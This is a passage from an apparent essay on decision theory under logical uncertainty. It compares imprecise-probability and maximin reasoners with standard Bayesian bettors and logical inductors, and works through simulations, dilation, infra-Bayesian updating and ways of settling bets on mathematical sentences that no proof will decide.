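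The reply is weaker when the game happens only once. A reasoner chooses drawer A if it puts both boxes in a single hypothesis, but drawer B if it makes each box a separate hypothesis and gives the two equal probability. Before it has learned anything, its choice depends on how it divides its uncertainty between the two levels, the kind of arbitrary division Soares complained about.

### Simulated bettors

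How much a bettor loses by being cautious while still learning is partly an empirical question. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis studied it with simulations in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), which they summarise in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. The simulated players bet on a coin of unknown bias. Their uncertainty is empirical, not logical, because no amount of thinking would tell them how the coin will land.

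In each game, a player watches four coin tosses and may then bet on a fifth. A ticket on heads costs δ, a random number between 0 and 1. A ticket on tails costs 1 − δ, and the winning ticket pays 1. A test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, which lands heads with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Players remember all the tosses they have seen in a test.

The standard Bayesian player, Stan, begins by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Stan's probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The imprecise players have a credal set in which the probability of heads initially ranges from 0.01 to 0.99, and after n tosses ranges from (h + 1)/(n + 100) to (h + 99)/(n + 100). Radzvilas and colleagues combined this set with nine decision rules. Some of these players matched Stan's profits for some biases, but none beat Stan, and Stan always did better when the bias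 was extreme.

Stan was also the best at avoiding net losses, although it bet in every game. Every player that bets will sometimes lose, but Stan's early winnings covered its later losses. Players that abstained more often had smaller winnings to cover theirs.

*A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each player abstained in 1,000 tests for each bias. The table gives the averages for a fair coin, and the other biases gave almost the same figures.

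| Player | How it chooses | Games without a bet, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | Highest expected value | 0 |
| Optimist | Highest average of best and worst expected values, with weight ¾ on the best | 0 |
| Regret | Smallest possible regret | 26 |
| Pessimist | As Optimist, but with weight ¾ on the worst | 39 |
| Maximin | Highest lower expectation | 77 |

Among the imprecise players, Optimist earned the most and Maximin the least. The figure of 77 follows from the design. A maximin player abstains whenever δ lies between its lowest and highest probabilities of heads. The gap between these probabilities is 98/(n + 100), which is 0.94 in the first game and 0.02 in the last. Adding up the gaps over all 1,000 games gives 77 expected abstentions, about 35 of them in the first 100 games.

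The same formulas give an estimate of the cost of caution. With a bias of 0.9, someone who knew the bias would earn 0.41 per game on average, or 410 over a test of a thousand games. Maximin's abstentions cost it about 8 of this, or 2%. In the first ten games, however, they cost about 2.6 of the 4.1 available, so caution takes a much larger share of earnings from a bettor who plays only ten games. Because the prices are random, they never reflect what a seller knows, and the simulations therefore measure the cost of caution only where there is no informed opponent to guard against.

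Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) work through one game in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* to show how Stan gains its advantage. The coin lands heads with probability 0.9, eight of the first nine tosses are heads, and a ticket on heads costs 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 0.82, so it correctly buys heads. Optimist, whose probabilities run from 0.08 to 0.98, buys tails and loses 0.2 on average, while Maximin would abstain.

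Optimist goes wrong because its estimates move too slowly from their starting point, which has little to do with caution. It in effect bets on heads whenever the midpoint of its range, (h + 50)/(n + 100), is above δ. A standard Bayesian who began as if it had already seen 100 tosses, half of them heads, would give heads that same probability. So in these games the best imprecise player makes the same bets as a precise one with a less suitable prior. Radzvilas and colleagues acknowledge that many standard Bayesians with other priors would do worse than the imprecise players. Their results support Stan's flat prior for this problem more strongly than they support precise probabilities in general.

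They also suggest a variant that might favour Maximin, in which players can bet on the total number of heads in all 5,000 tosses of a test. They say Stan would be confident from the start that the total would be near 2,500, and would lose money betting on this if the coin was biased. But Stan's flat prior makes every total from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. The problem would instead affect a player that was sure the coin was fair, like the reasoner who treats 1,000 digits of π as independent fair tosses.

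Imprecise players can do better if they narrow their ranges faster. *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023) tested players that take their ranges from confidence intervals, a standard way to estimate a frequency from a sample. Some matched the standard Bayesian, but only with certain confidence levels and decision rules.

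Peden and colleagues tested another method, called Alpha Cut, which drops the members of a credal set that have predicted much worse than the best member. It can learn even when the set contains every possible bias, so it avoids the belief inertia that keeps a worst-case value at zero. In the simulations, it raised the lowest probability of each outcome to at least three quarters of the highest. An Optimist player using Alpha Cut did no better than the ordinary Optimist.

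Alpha Cut also exposes a player to sure losses. After three heads in four tosses, the lowest probability is 0.74 for heads and 0.72 for tails, which add up to more than 1. If tickets on heads and tails cost 0.6 each, even a maximin player that considers the offers separately will buy both, paying 1.2 for a certain return of 1.

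## How each valuation changes as the reasoner thinks longer

A reasoner that bets on mathematics can learn about its bets by proving theorems, without observing anything. Adding a theorem to D removes the plausible worlds where the theorem is false and adds no new ones. So if the reasoner doesn't trade in the meantime, the worst-case value of its holdings, which is their smallest payoff over the plausible worlds, never falls. For the same reason, their best-case value never rises.

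An expected value can rise or fall. Suppose the reasoner owns a $1 ticket on φ, gives φ a probability of 0.5 and ψ a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. When it proves a theorem, it conditions on the theorem by dropping the worlds the theorem excludes and scaling up the probabilities of the others in proportion.

| What the reasoner has proved | Worst-case value | Expected value | Best-case value |
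|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0.50 | $1 |
| "φ or ψ" | $0 | $0.83 | $1 |
| "If φ, then ψ" | $0 | $0.17 | $1 |

An expected-value reasoner might pay 50 cents for this ticket and an hour later value it at 17 cents. A worst-case reasoner never comes to value a bet below what it paid, because the bet still returns at least that much in every plausible world. Thinking also never lowers the highest return it can guarantee from a fixed set of options, so it has no reason to avoid a proof that takes no resources to obtain. All this assumes that the reasoner never has to withdraw a faulty theorem from D.

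### Good's argument for thinking

I. J. Good called a probability "dynamic" if it can change through thought alone. He applied the idea to computer chess, where the rules and the position already determine who wins with best play, but a program's estimate changes as it examines more moves. The expected values in the table are also dynamic.

Good also proved in 1967 that a coherent agent who follows Savage's decision theory always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper. The proof is that whichever option looks best now will still be available after the agent sees the evidence. Given any possible evidence, the option that then looks best has an expected value at least as high as the original option's, so its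 average over all the possibilities is at least as high too.

To apply this to thinking, let H be "the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π is 1", M be "P = NP", and S be "H and M have the same truth value". Mathematicians often prove that two open statements are equivalent without settling either, though a theorem connecting this digit to P = NP would be astonishing. Suppose an expected-value reasoner gives H a probability of 0.5 and M a probability of 0.8, treats them as independent, and can pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true.

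If the reasoner doesn't investigate S, it buys the ticket and expects to make 5 cents. If it proves S, H becomes as probable as M, and the expected profit rises to 35 cents. If it refutes S, the probability of H falls to 0.2 and it doesn't buy the ticket. Each result has probability one half, so settling S raises the average profit to 17.5 cents, a gain of 12.5 cents. For other probabilities of M, the gain is between 0 and 22.5 cents. It is zero if the probability of M is between 0.45 and 0.55, because the reasoner then buys the ticket whether it proves or refutes S.

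These are averages, and thinking longer can still lead to a worse outcome. If the digit is 1 and P ≠ NP, the reasoner refutes S and turns down a winning ticket.

Calculation often makes a lemma highly probable without proving it, and conditioning does not cover this case. *The Value of Knowledge* discusses Richard Jeffrey's generalisation of conditioning to such evidence, and extends Good's theorem to other kinds of learning, including deliberation. The argument works only if the reasoner's current probability is the average of the probabilities it might have later, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. Conditioning always satisfies this requirement.

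### A theorem that makes a credal set less precise

Now suppose the reasoner has no opinion about P = NP. For every number m from 0 to 1, its credal set contains a distribution that gives M probability m. In all of these distributions, H has probability one half and is independent of M. The ticket on H has a lower expectation of 50 cents, so a maximin reasoner buys it for 45 cents.

Under each distribution, H and M are both true with probability m/2 and both false with probability (1 − m)/2. The sum of these is the probability of S, which is 1/2 whatever m is. After a proof of S, the probability of H is m/2 divided by 1/2, which is m, and after a refutation it is 1 − m. Either way, the probability of H can now be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the distribution.

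| How the reasoner values the ticket on H | Before settling S | If S is true | If S is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected value, with M at 0.8 | $0.50 | $0.80 | $0.20 |
| Lower expectation, with M anywhere from 0 to 1 | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |

The worst-case value is always the smallest of the values it might have later, while the expected value is the average of its possible later values. The lower expectation is higher here than either of its possible later values, which statisticians call dilation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld reported an example to Good after his 1967 paper.

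A maximin reasoner that settles S will refuse the ticket whatever it finds, and so make nothing. If it foresees this, it will pay up to 5 cents to avoid thinking about S, even though thinking is free. If it has already bought the ticket, settling S can cost it more, because it would then accept one cent for the ticket and be left with a certain loss of 44 cents.

This is consistent with the rule that a new judgement can only raise a lower expectation, because a judgement only removes distributions, whereas conditioning changes every one that remains. The problem does not arise for a reasoner with no judgements, because conditioning the set of all distributions gives the set of all distributions over fewer worlds, and the lower expectation is still the worst-case value.

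Dilation can also occur without the unusual sentence S. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) considers an agent that knows the probability of an event but not how the event depends on something it is about to observe. After the observation, every probability for the event is possible. If the agent must then guess whether the event happened, the cautious rule is to guess at random, which is right half the time. If the event's original probability was 0.9, the agent could instead ignore the observation, guess that the event happened, and be right 90% of the time. A reasoner with a precise probability for a digit could therefore lose that precision after learning almost any theorem, unless it had already judged the theorem irrelevant to the digit.

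### Planning before the proof arrives

One reply is that the reasoner should choose a complete policy, meaning an action for each possible result, before it learns anything. Iskandar (2026) values information this way in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*. A maximin reasoner picks the policy with the highest lower expectation.

Always buying the ticket on H earns an expected 5 cents for every m. Buying only after a proof of S earns half of (m − 0.45), which is a loss of 22.5 cents if m is 0, and buying only after a refutation has the same worst case. The reasoner therefore plans to buy whether it proves or refutes S, so settling S is worth 0 cents instead of minus 5. On this approach information never has a negative value, because the reasoner can always choose a policy that ignores it.

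Information can be worth more to a maximin reasoner than to anyone with a single probability. Suppose a reasoner may take one free $1 ticket, either on M or on not-M. For a maximin reasoner, each ticket has a lower expectation of zero. If it first learned whether P = NP, it would be certain of $1, so it would pay up to $1 to find out. Someone who gives M the probability m would pay at most the smaller of m and 1 − m dollars, which is never more than 50 cents. Iskandar notes that results of this kind can change if the reasoner may choose at random. Here, tossing a fair coin to pick the ticket already secures an expected 50 cents, so the maximin reasoner would pay at most 50 cents for the answer.

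*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) treats the decision as a game against a bookie who picks a distribution from the credal set, and relates the choice between planning and updating to what the bookie knows when picking. If the bookie must pick before the information arrives, the agent sometimes does best to ignore it. If the bookie picks afterwards, he could set m to 0 after a proof of S and to 1 after a refutation. That would make the ticket on H worthless, so the agent should refuse it. The first game seems a better model of P = NP, because whether P = NP doesn't depend on what anyone proves.

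Planning is hard for a limited reasoner, though. It has to list the theorems it might prove and decide what it would do after each. It must also keep to the plan even when it would choose differently using its updated credal set.

### Accepting the wider range

Some philosophers reply that dilation is the correct response to the evidence. S is irrelevant to H only if M has a probability of exactly one half. The encyclopedia compares the credal set to a group of people who disagree about M. They all initially give H a probability of one half. After learning S, they disagree about H as well, but none of them has reasoned badly.

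The philosopher Roger White objects that dilation violates the reflection principle, which says that your present opinion should match what you expect your later opinion to be. If you know that your probability for H will range from 0 to 1 whatever you learn, it should already have that range. Defenders of dilation answer that each distribution in the credal set satisfies the principle individually. They add that proving S and refuting S lead to different credal sets, even though H has the same range in both. After a proof, the distributions that give M a high probability also give H a high probability, while after a refutation they give H a low one.

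Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proves that agents with coherent credal sets defer to their better-informed selves in one precisely defined sense. Even so, the maximin reasoner still pays 5 cents to stay ignorant. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, prefer decision rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Under maximality, for example, the reasoner may either buy or refuse the ticket once H has dilated, so it need not lose the 5 cents.

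I find it easier to defend the change in belief than the payment.

### Changing the update rule

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) presents a similar case with a fair coin and a fight between two people whose chances nobody knows. It argues that imprecise probabilities always require choosing an update rule, such as conditioning every distribution, and that this choice depends on assumptions about how the information came to be missing.

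Another rule, which resembles Alpha Cut, keeps only the distributions that gave the new theorem the highest probability, then conditions them on the theorem. Keeping only those makes no difference in the example, because every distribution gave S a probability of one half. But if the reasoner drops the assumption of independence and starts with every distribution that gives H a probability of one half, the rule keeps only those that give S a probability of 1. Under these, H and M always match, so M also has a probability of one half.

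H then keeps its precise probability, but the probability of M, which could have been anything before, becomes exactly one half. A refutation of S has the same effect. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* calls this narrowing contraction and considers it no less unsettling than dilation. The reasoner would have reached an exact probability for P = NP by comparing it with a digit it knows nothing about.

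### The infra-Bayesian update

After a proof, an infra-Bayesian reasoner keeps two pieces of information that conditioning discards. It leaves each distribution unnormalised, so the probabilities of the remaining worlds add up to the theorem's probability under that distribution before the proof. It also gives each distribution an offset, which records what the reasoner would have expected to earn in the worlds the proof ruled out.

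Suppose one distribution gave a theorem a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Conditioning on the theorem then treats the two alike, although the first predicted it far better. Without normalisation, the reasoner's choice has little effect on the total under the second distribution. Because that total is small, it would always look like the worst case if the offset did not add back the reasoner's expected earnings elsewhere under that distribution.

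In the example with S, suppose the reasoner has 45 cents, which it can keep or spend on the ticket. It plans to buy the ticket if it refutes S, but it has just proved S.

| Probability of M | Offset | Total if it buys | Total if it keeps the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 72.5 cents |
| 0.5 | 25 cents | 50 cents | 47.5 cents |
| 1 | 0 | 50 cents | 22.5 cents |

The smallest total is 50 cents for buying and 22.5 cents for keeping the money, so the reasoner buys, as it would have planned at the start. The full rule then shifts and rescales the totals, which doesn't change their order. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described an equivalent rule in 1993.

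The rule ensures dynamic consistency, meaning that if two plans differ only in what they do after some observation, and one looks better once the reasoner has updated on that observation, then it did not look worse at the start. But the rule can preserve a poor plan. If the reasoner had planned to keep its money after refuting S, the offset would be 22.5 cents for every m. After a proof of S, keeping the money would then guarantee a total of 45 cents, while buying would guarantee only 22.5 cents, so the reasoner would never buy and would miss the 50 cents.

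The drawback of consistency is that the update depends on the payoffs. Two reasoners with the same credal set and the same proof may value a ticket differently because they had different bets on the result that didn't occur.

*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the theory to counterfactual mugging, where the choice depends on this concern for unobserved results. In a common version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid after tails. Planning to pay gains you $4,950 on average, but someone who conditions on having seen tails gains nothing by paying. If a digit of π replaces the coin, a reasoner that computes the digit and still follows the plan can end up paying $100 for the sake of a case it has proved impossible. That seems harder to accept than paying after a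 coin toss that could have gone the other way.

### Trusting later prices

A logical inductor has one price for each sentence, so it has no range of probabilities to widen. Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, and let f(n) be some day after day n. The price of φₙ on day f(n) is the output of a long computation, which the reasoner can estimate on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the gap between this estimate and the price of φₙ on day n approaches zero as n grows. If today's prices were predictably too low, a trader could keep buying shares and selling them later at a profit.

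Another theorem shows, roughly, that the reasoner trusts its later confidence. Even if it now thinks φ is unlikely, it gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95 conditional on its own later price for φ being above 95 cents.

A reasoner can't defer exactly to its later prices on every sentence. Let φₙ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false, so its probability on that condition should be close to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one, which gives only partial weight to prices just above 50 cents. The reasoner gives φₙ a very low probability on the condition that the later price is exactly 50 cents, but a probability of roughly one half on the condition that the price is extremely close to 50 cents, because no efficient trader can tell which side of the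 threshold it will fall on.

Good's argument requires current prices to match expected later prices. A logical inductor's prices do so in the long run, so it then has grounds to expect more thinking to improve its choices. However, Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm does not select which calculations to run, so a reasoner that used its prices would need another method to choose which ones are worth the computing time.

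## Bets that no proof will settle

Thinking longer settles a bet only if a proof exists. The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" states that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that the axioms cannot prove this sentence unless they are inconsistent. If they prove only truths, they cannot refute it either, so the sentence is independent. However many theorems D contains, the sentence is true in some plausible worlds and false in others, so a ticket on it is worth $0 in the worst case and $1 in the best case.

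Even a reasoner that knew every theorem of Peano arithmetic would face this gap, so unlimited computing power would not end the two schools' disagreement about the ticket. Both schools also have to allow for the possibility that the ticket never pays out.

### Betting on proof instead of truth

Weatherson (2001), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, treats a bet on A as worth $1 only once someone knows that A is true. A pair of bets on A and not-A may then be worth less than $1, because it's possible that neither will ever pay. One of his examples is a bet on whether a man murdered his wife. Even if the prize earns interest until the truth comes out, it can make sense to pay less than 50 cents for each side, since it may never come out.

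Suppose a reasoner pays at most 30 cents for a bet on φ and at most 30 cents for a bet on not-φ. In Walley's theory, the two bets together could still be worth $1. Weatherson instead keeps the rule that P(A) + P(B) = P("A or B") + P("A and B"), which makes a bet on "φ or not-φ" worth 60 cents. He does this by using intuitionistic logic, where establishing "A or B" requires establishing A or establishing B, so "φ or not-φ" is not a law and need not have probability 1. He argues that degrees of belief are then safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the laws of probability adapted to that logic.

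As *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out, ordinary coherent probabilities are a special case of intuitionistic probabilities. So the possibility that some bets are never settled removes one argument for coherence, but doesn't give a reason to abandon coherence. Weatherson's argument also assumes that the bettor is logically omniscient, though only about intuitionistic logic.

A contract can avoid the problem with a deadline. In *Payment Channels with Proofs* (2025), Alice stakes 50 units of a currency that Bob will have no proof of a sentence by a certain date, and Bob stakes 10 that he will. Bob would win a pot of 60 for his 10, so the bet is fair if his chance of having a proof is 1/6. If Charlie offers to stake 50 that he will have one, Alice prefers his offer, and the implied chance rises to 1/2. If Daria has secretly found a proof, she will stake as much as she can, which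 pushes the implied chance towards 1.

A bet that someone will prove φ by a given deadline always settles on time, but its payoff depends on whether φ is proved, not on whether φ is true. If φ is independent, a bet on a proof of φ and a bet on a proof of not-φ should both be priced at zero, whatever the deadline. These prices equal the worst-case values of shares in φ and not-φ, and they are the same for every independent sentence.

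### Why the price never settles at 0 or 1

In a logical inductor, by contrast, the limiting prices of φ and not-φ add up to $1, even if φ is independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of a sentence approaches $1 only if the axioms prove the sentence, and $0 only if they refute it.

The proof uses the trader described earlier, which buys one share of φ at 50 cents, another at 25 cents and so on. If the price of φ approached zero even though the axioms do not refute φ, this trader would exploit the prices.

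Applying the argument to not-φ shows that the price of φ cannot approach 1 unless the axioms prove φ. If they do prove φ, the argument fails because no plausible world makes not-φ true once the proof is in D.

The theorem gives no figure for how far the price stays from 0 and 1. A related result gives a minimum price of C × 2^(−κ), where κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the sentence. Adding ten bits to that length divides the minimum by about a thousand. But C is an unspecified positive constant, so the formula does not give a numerical minimum for any particular sentence.

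The minimum can also seem too generous. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic gives a positive limiting price to "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", although the axioms refute this for 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. This is because some worlds consistent with the axioms contain extra "numbers" beyond these. An answer posted under *Updating on the observations "ϕ(n) for all 0≤n≤N", the probability of ∀nϕ(n)* explains that logical induction cannot determine whether it is dealing with the ordinary numbers alone. Checking more cases therefore never brings the price of the general claim to 1.

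### Why prices cannot stay constant

A trader may be able to exploit a reasoner who prices independent sentences with a fixed probability distribution. Suppose the language contains atoms c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on that the axioms do not mention, and the reasoner treats them as independent tosses of a fair coin. The sentence "c₁ and c₂ and … and cₖ" then always costs 2⁻ᵏ dollars. A trader can buy one share of this sentence on each day k and spend less than $1 in total. In the plausible worlds where all the atoms are true, its k shares are worth $1 each after k days, so its possible gain grows without limit while its possible loss stays below $1.

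Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a program can list infinitely many sentences that are consistent with the axioms and with each other, the limiting prices of those sentences are all above some positive number. A logical inductor can therefore give positive probability to a theory with infinitely many axioms, such as standard set theory. If it treated each of those axioms as an independent coin toss, the whole theory would have probability zero.

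No constant distribution is a logical inductor, however carefully it is chosen. If a logical inductor's prices never changed, they would equal their limits, which are exactly 1 for provable sentences, exactly 0 for refutable ones, and somewhere in between for independent ones. Since a logical inductor's prices must be computable, a program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by computing its price, which no program can do for every sentence.

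The axioms do not determine the limiting prices either. By the general result, the limiting price of "c₁ and … and cₖ" is above 2⁻ᵏ when k is large enough. The limiting prices of the 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for these atoms add up to 1, so some other combination has a price below 2⁻ᵏ. Exchanging each atom that this combination makes false with its negation throughout the market gives another logical inductor over the same axioms, with the two combinations' prices swapped. The reasoner cannot always resolve such differences by averaging, because an average of logical inductors need not be a logical inductor, as the title *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* indicates.

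These prices are still useful if mathematicians later adopt φ as an axiom. If φ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents, the price of ψ conditional on φ is 12/40, or 30 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such conditional prices form a logical inductor for the axioms with φ added. Early on, a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" works for these sentences might price φ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. The ratio would then be 12, so the definition caps it at 1. If the price of φ were zero, the ratio could not be calculated.

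### No payout rule for every sentence

For simple claims, a contract could also pay according to the evidence so far, without waiting for a proof. A share in "some x satisfies P" can pay $1 when someone finds such an x. A share in "every x satisfies P" can pay $1 immediately, but the holder must return the money if someone finds an exception.

The natural rule of valuing a share on day t by checking only the numbers up to t can fail for more complex claims. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, discuss the claim that some x is at least as large as every y. This is false because there is no largest number. But t is at least as large as every number up to t, so the rule would value the share at $1 every day.

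Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other rule works for all sentences. A rule here is any program that gives a share a value each day, and it works if the values approach $1 when the sentence is true and $0 when it is false. "The values approach $1" means that for every margin there is some day such that on every later day the value is within that margin of $1. This statement has three layers of "every" and "some". If the rule worked for sentences with four layers, a three-layer statement would define which of them are true. Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth rules this out.

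Two layers are enough to defeat any such rule. Let L be the sentence "there is some day such that on every later day the rule values L at less than 50 cents". Gödel's methods allow a sentence of arithmetic to refer to itself like this. If L is true, the rule fails because L's value stays below 50 cents from some day on and cannot approach $1. If L is false, the rule also fails, because a value approaching $0 would eventually stay below 50 cents, which would make L true.

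### Shares as options and obligations

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose instead to settle shares by playing a game adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. A share in "some x satisfies P" is an option, which its holder may exchange for a share in "at least one number on this list satisfies P", for any finite list the holder chooses. A share in "every x satisfies P" is an obligation, which its holder must exchange for a share in "all the numbers on this list satisfy P", for any finite list the opponent chooses. Play continues until a direct computation can settle the remaining share.

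For example, take the claim that 100 sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal digits of π. The holder of a share names a finite list of starting positions, and someone computes the digits there. The share pays $1 if a run of 100 sevens starts at any of those positions, and nothing otherwise. A holder who doesn't yet know of such a run does better to wait, because naming a list too early uses up the option.

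Gödel claimed that for every n there is a nonzero digit between the n-th and n²-th digits of π. In a bet on this claim, the opponent rather than the holder names the list of values of n. If he chooses the numbers from 2 to 1,000, the holder collects $1, because each of those stretches contains a nonzero digit. The opponent wins only if he can name an n for which the claim fails.

The game also gives the right answer for the claim that some x is at least as large as every y. If the holder chooses 5 and 1,000 as candidates for x, the opponent replies with y = 1,001 and wins.

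Programs trade these shares in the market, and buyers of a sentence play against buyers of its negation. Each program can spend only the cash it has and sell only the shares it owns. Exploiting the market means making unlimited cash from a limited stake, so unsettled shares do not count as gains, although they do in logical induction. By the main theorem, a sentence's price approaches $1 if some program can win the game for it against every opposing program, and $0 if some program can do the same for its negation.

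The table compares the limiting prices of three sentences, assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only truths.

| Sentence | Logical inductor over Peano arithmetic | Market for the game |
|---|---|---|
| Peano arithmetic is consistent | Strictly between $0 and $1 | $1 |
| For every program there is a time by which it stops, if it ever stops | $1 | Not determined by the theorem |
| Some x is at least as large as every y | $0 | $0 |

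In the first row, the opponent must name numbers that might encode a proof of 0 = 1, and he loses no matter which numbers he names. The game therefore gives the answer that holds for the ordinary numbers, which logical induction cannot single out. The second sentence is easy to prove, but to win, its holder must name a time limit long enough for whatever programs the opponent picks. No program can always do this, because it would solve the halting problem. The opponent has no sure way to win either, because every list he names has a long enough time limit.

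Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction takes a set of axioms as given and cannot explain why anyone should trust them. In their market, people could come to trust a formal theory because traders who rely on it make money. They also note that playing one side of a game may take more computation than playing the other, which would distort the price in a real market.

The $1 in the first row also depends on opponents eventually making a move. Players may pass while they work out a move, and the rules set no deadline, so an opponent who is bound to lose can keep passing and the holder never receives the dollar. The short proof of the main theorem does not deal with this. Without some penalty for delay, stalling can leave a bet unsettled, just as the lack of a proof can.

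### Contracts redeemable at the market price

A market can work without any notion of truth. Suppose traders buy and sell goods whose prices always stay between $0 and $1, and nothing outside the market has to fix those prices. Someone who sells a share of G short must set aside $1, the most it could cost to buy the share back. That $1 minus the share owed serves as a share of "not-G", which is worth 60 cents when G costs 40 cents.

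There is then more than one way to build a contract for "G or H". One version lets its holder redeem it at any time for either G or H, so it is worth the higher of the two prices. If G is at 40 cents, this version of "G or not-G" is worth 60 cents. It is always worth at least 50 cents, but it is worth $1 only if the price of G is $0 or $1. Another version pays the sum of the two prices, up to a maximum of $1, so its "G or not-G" is always worth $1.

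The two contracts agree if every price is 0 or 1, but the prices of independent sentences never settle at either value. Whether "φ or not-φ" is worth $1 therefore depends on which contract the traders agreed to use. The holder of either contract can collect without waiting for a proof, but the payout depends on what other traders will pay for G, so the reasoner can't use it as an independent check on whether that price is sensible.

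### Gains that nobody collects

Logical induction gives traders credit for shares that may never pay, and one can object that these gains are worthless. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that traders can expose bad prices even if they trade only sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Their example is the portfolio of φ and ψ shares, which is worth more than it cost in every plausible world once "φ or ψ" is in D. An exchange could let holders collect this gain by paying $1 for each pair of shares, and it would not lose money because the pair is worth at least $1 in every plausible world.

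No such exchange could help the trader that buys φ at 50 cents, 25 cents and so on. Its shares are worthless in the plausible worlds where φ is false, so nobody could safely give it cash for them. A critic might therefore count only gains that a trader makes in every plausible world. The proofs that prices converge and are coherent in the limit would still work under this rule, because the traders in those proofs make guaranteed profits.

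But the weaker test would let a reasoner become certain of not-φ without proof. In a logical inductor for the axioms plus not-φ, the price of φ approaches zero. Adding an axiom only removes plausible worlds, so a trader with an unlimited guaranteed profit under the original axioms would also have one under the larger set. No efficient trader can have such a profit against this inductor, so its prices pass the weaker test.

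Another reason to count these gains is that the reasoner takes the opposite side of every trade. After selling 20 shares of φ at the falling prices, it has collected less than $1 and owes $20 if φ is true. The reasoner's worst-case loss is the trader's gain in the trader's best plausible world, so the logical induction criterion protects the reasoner from unlimited worst-case losses.

The critic can answer that if φ is independent, nobody will ever demand the $20. The critic is right if only a proof from the present axioms counts and the reasoner knows that φ is independent. But no program can identify all the independent sentences, and mathematicians may later accept new axioms that settle φ. Nobody has ruled out a proof of P = NP, so a reasoner that sold shares in it for almost nothing could not be sure it would never have to pay.
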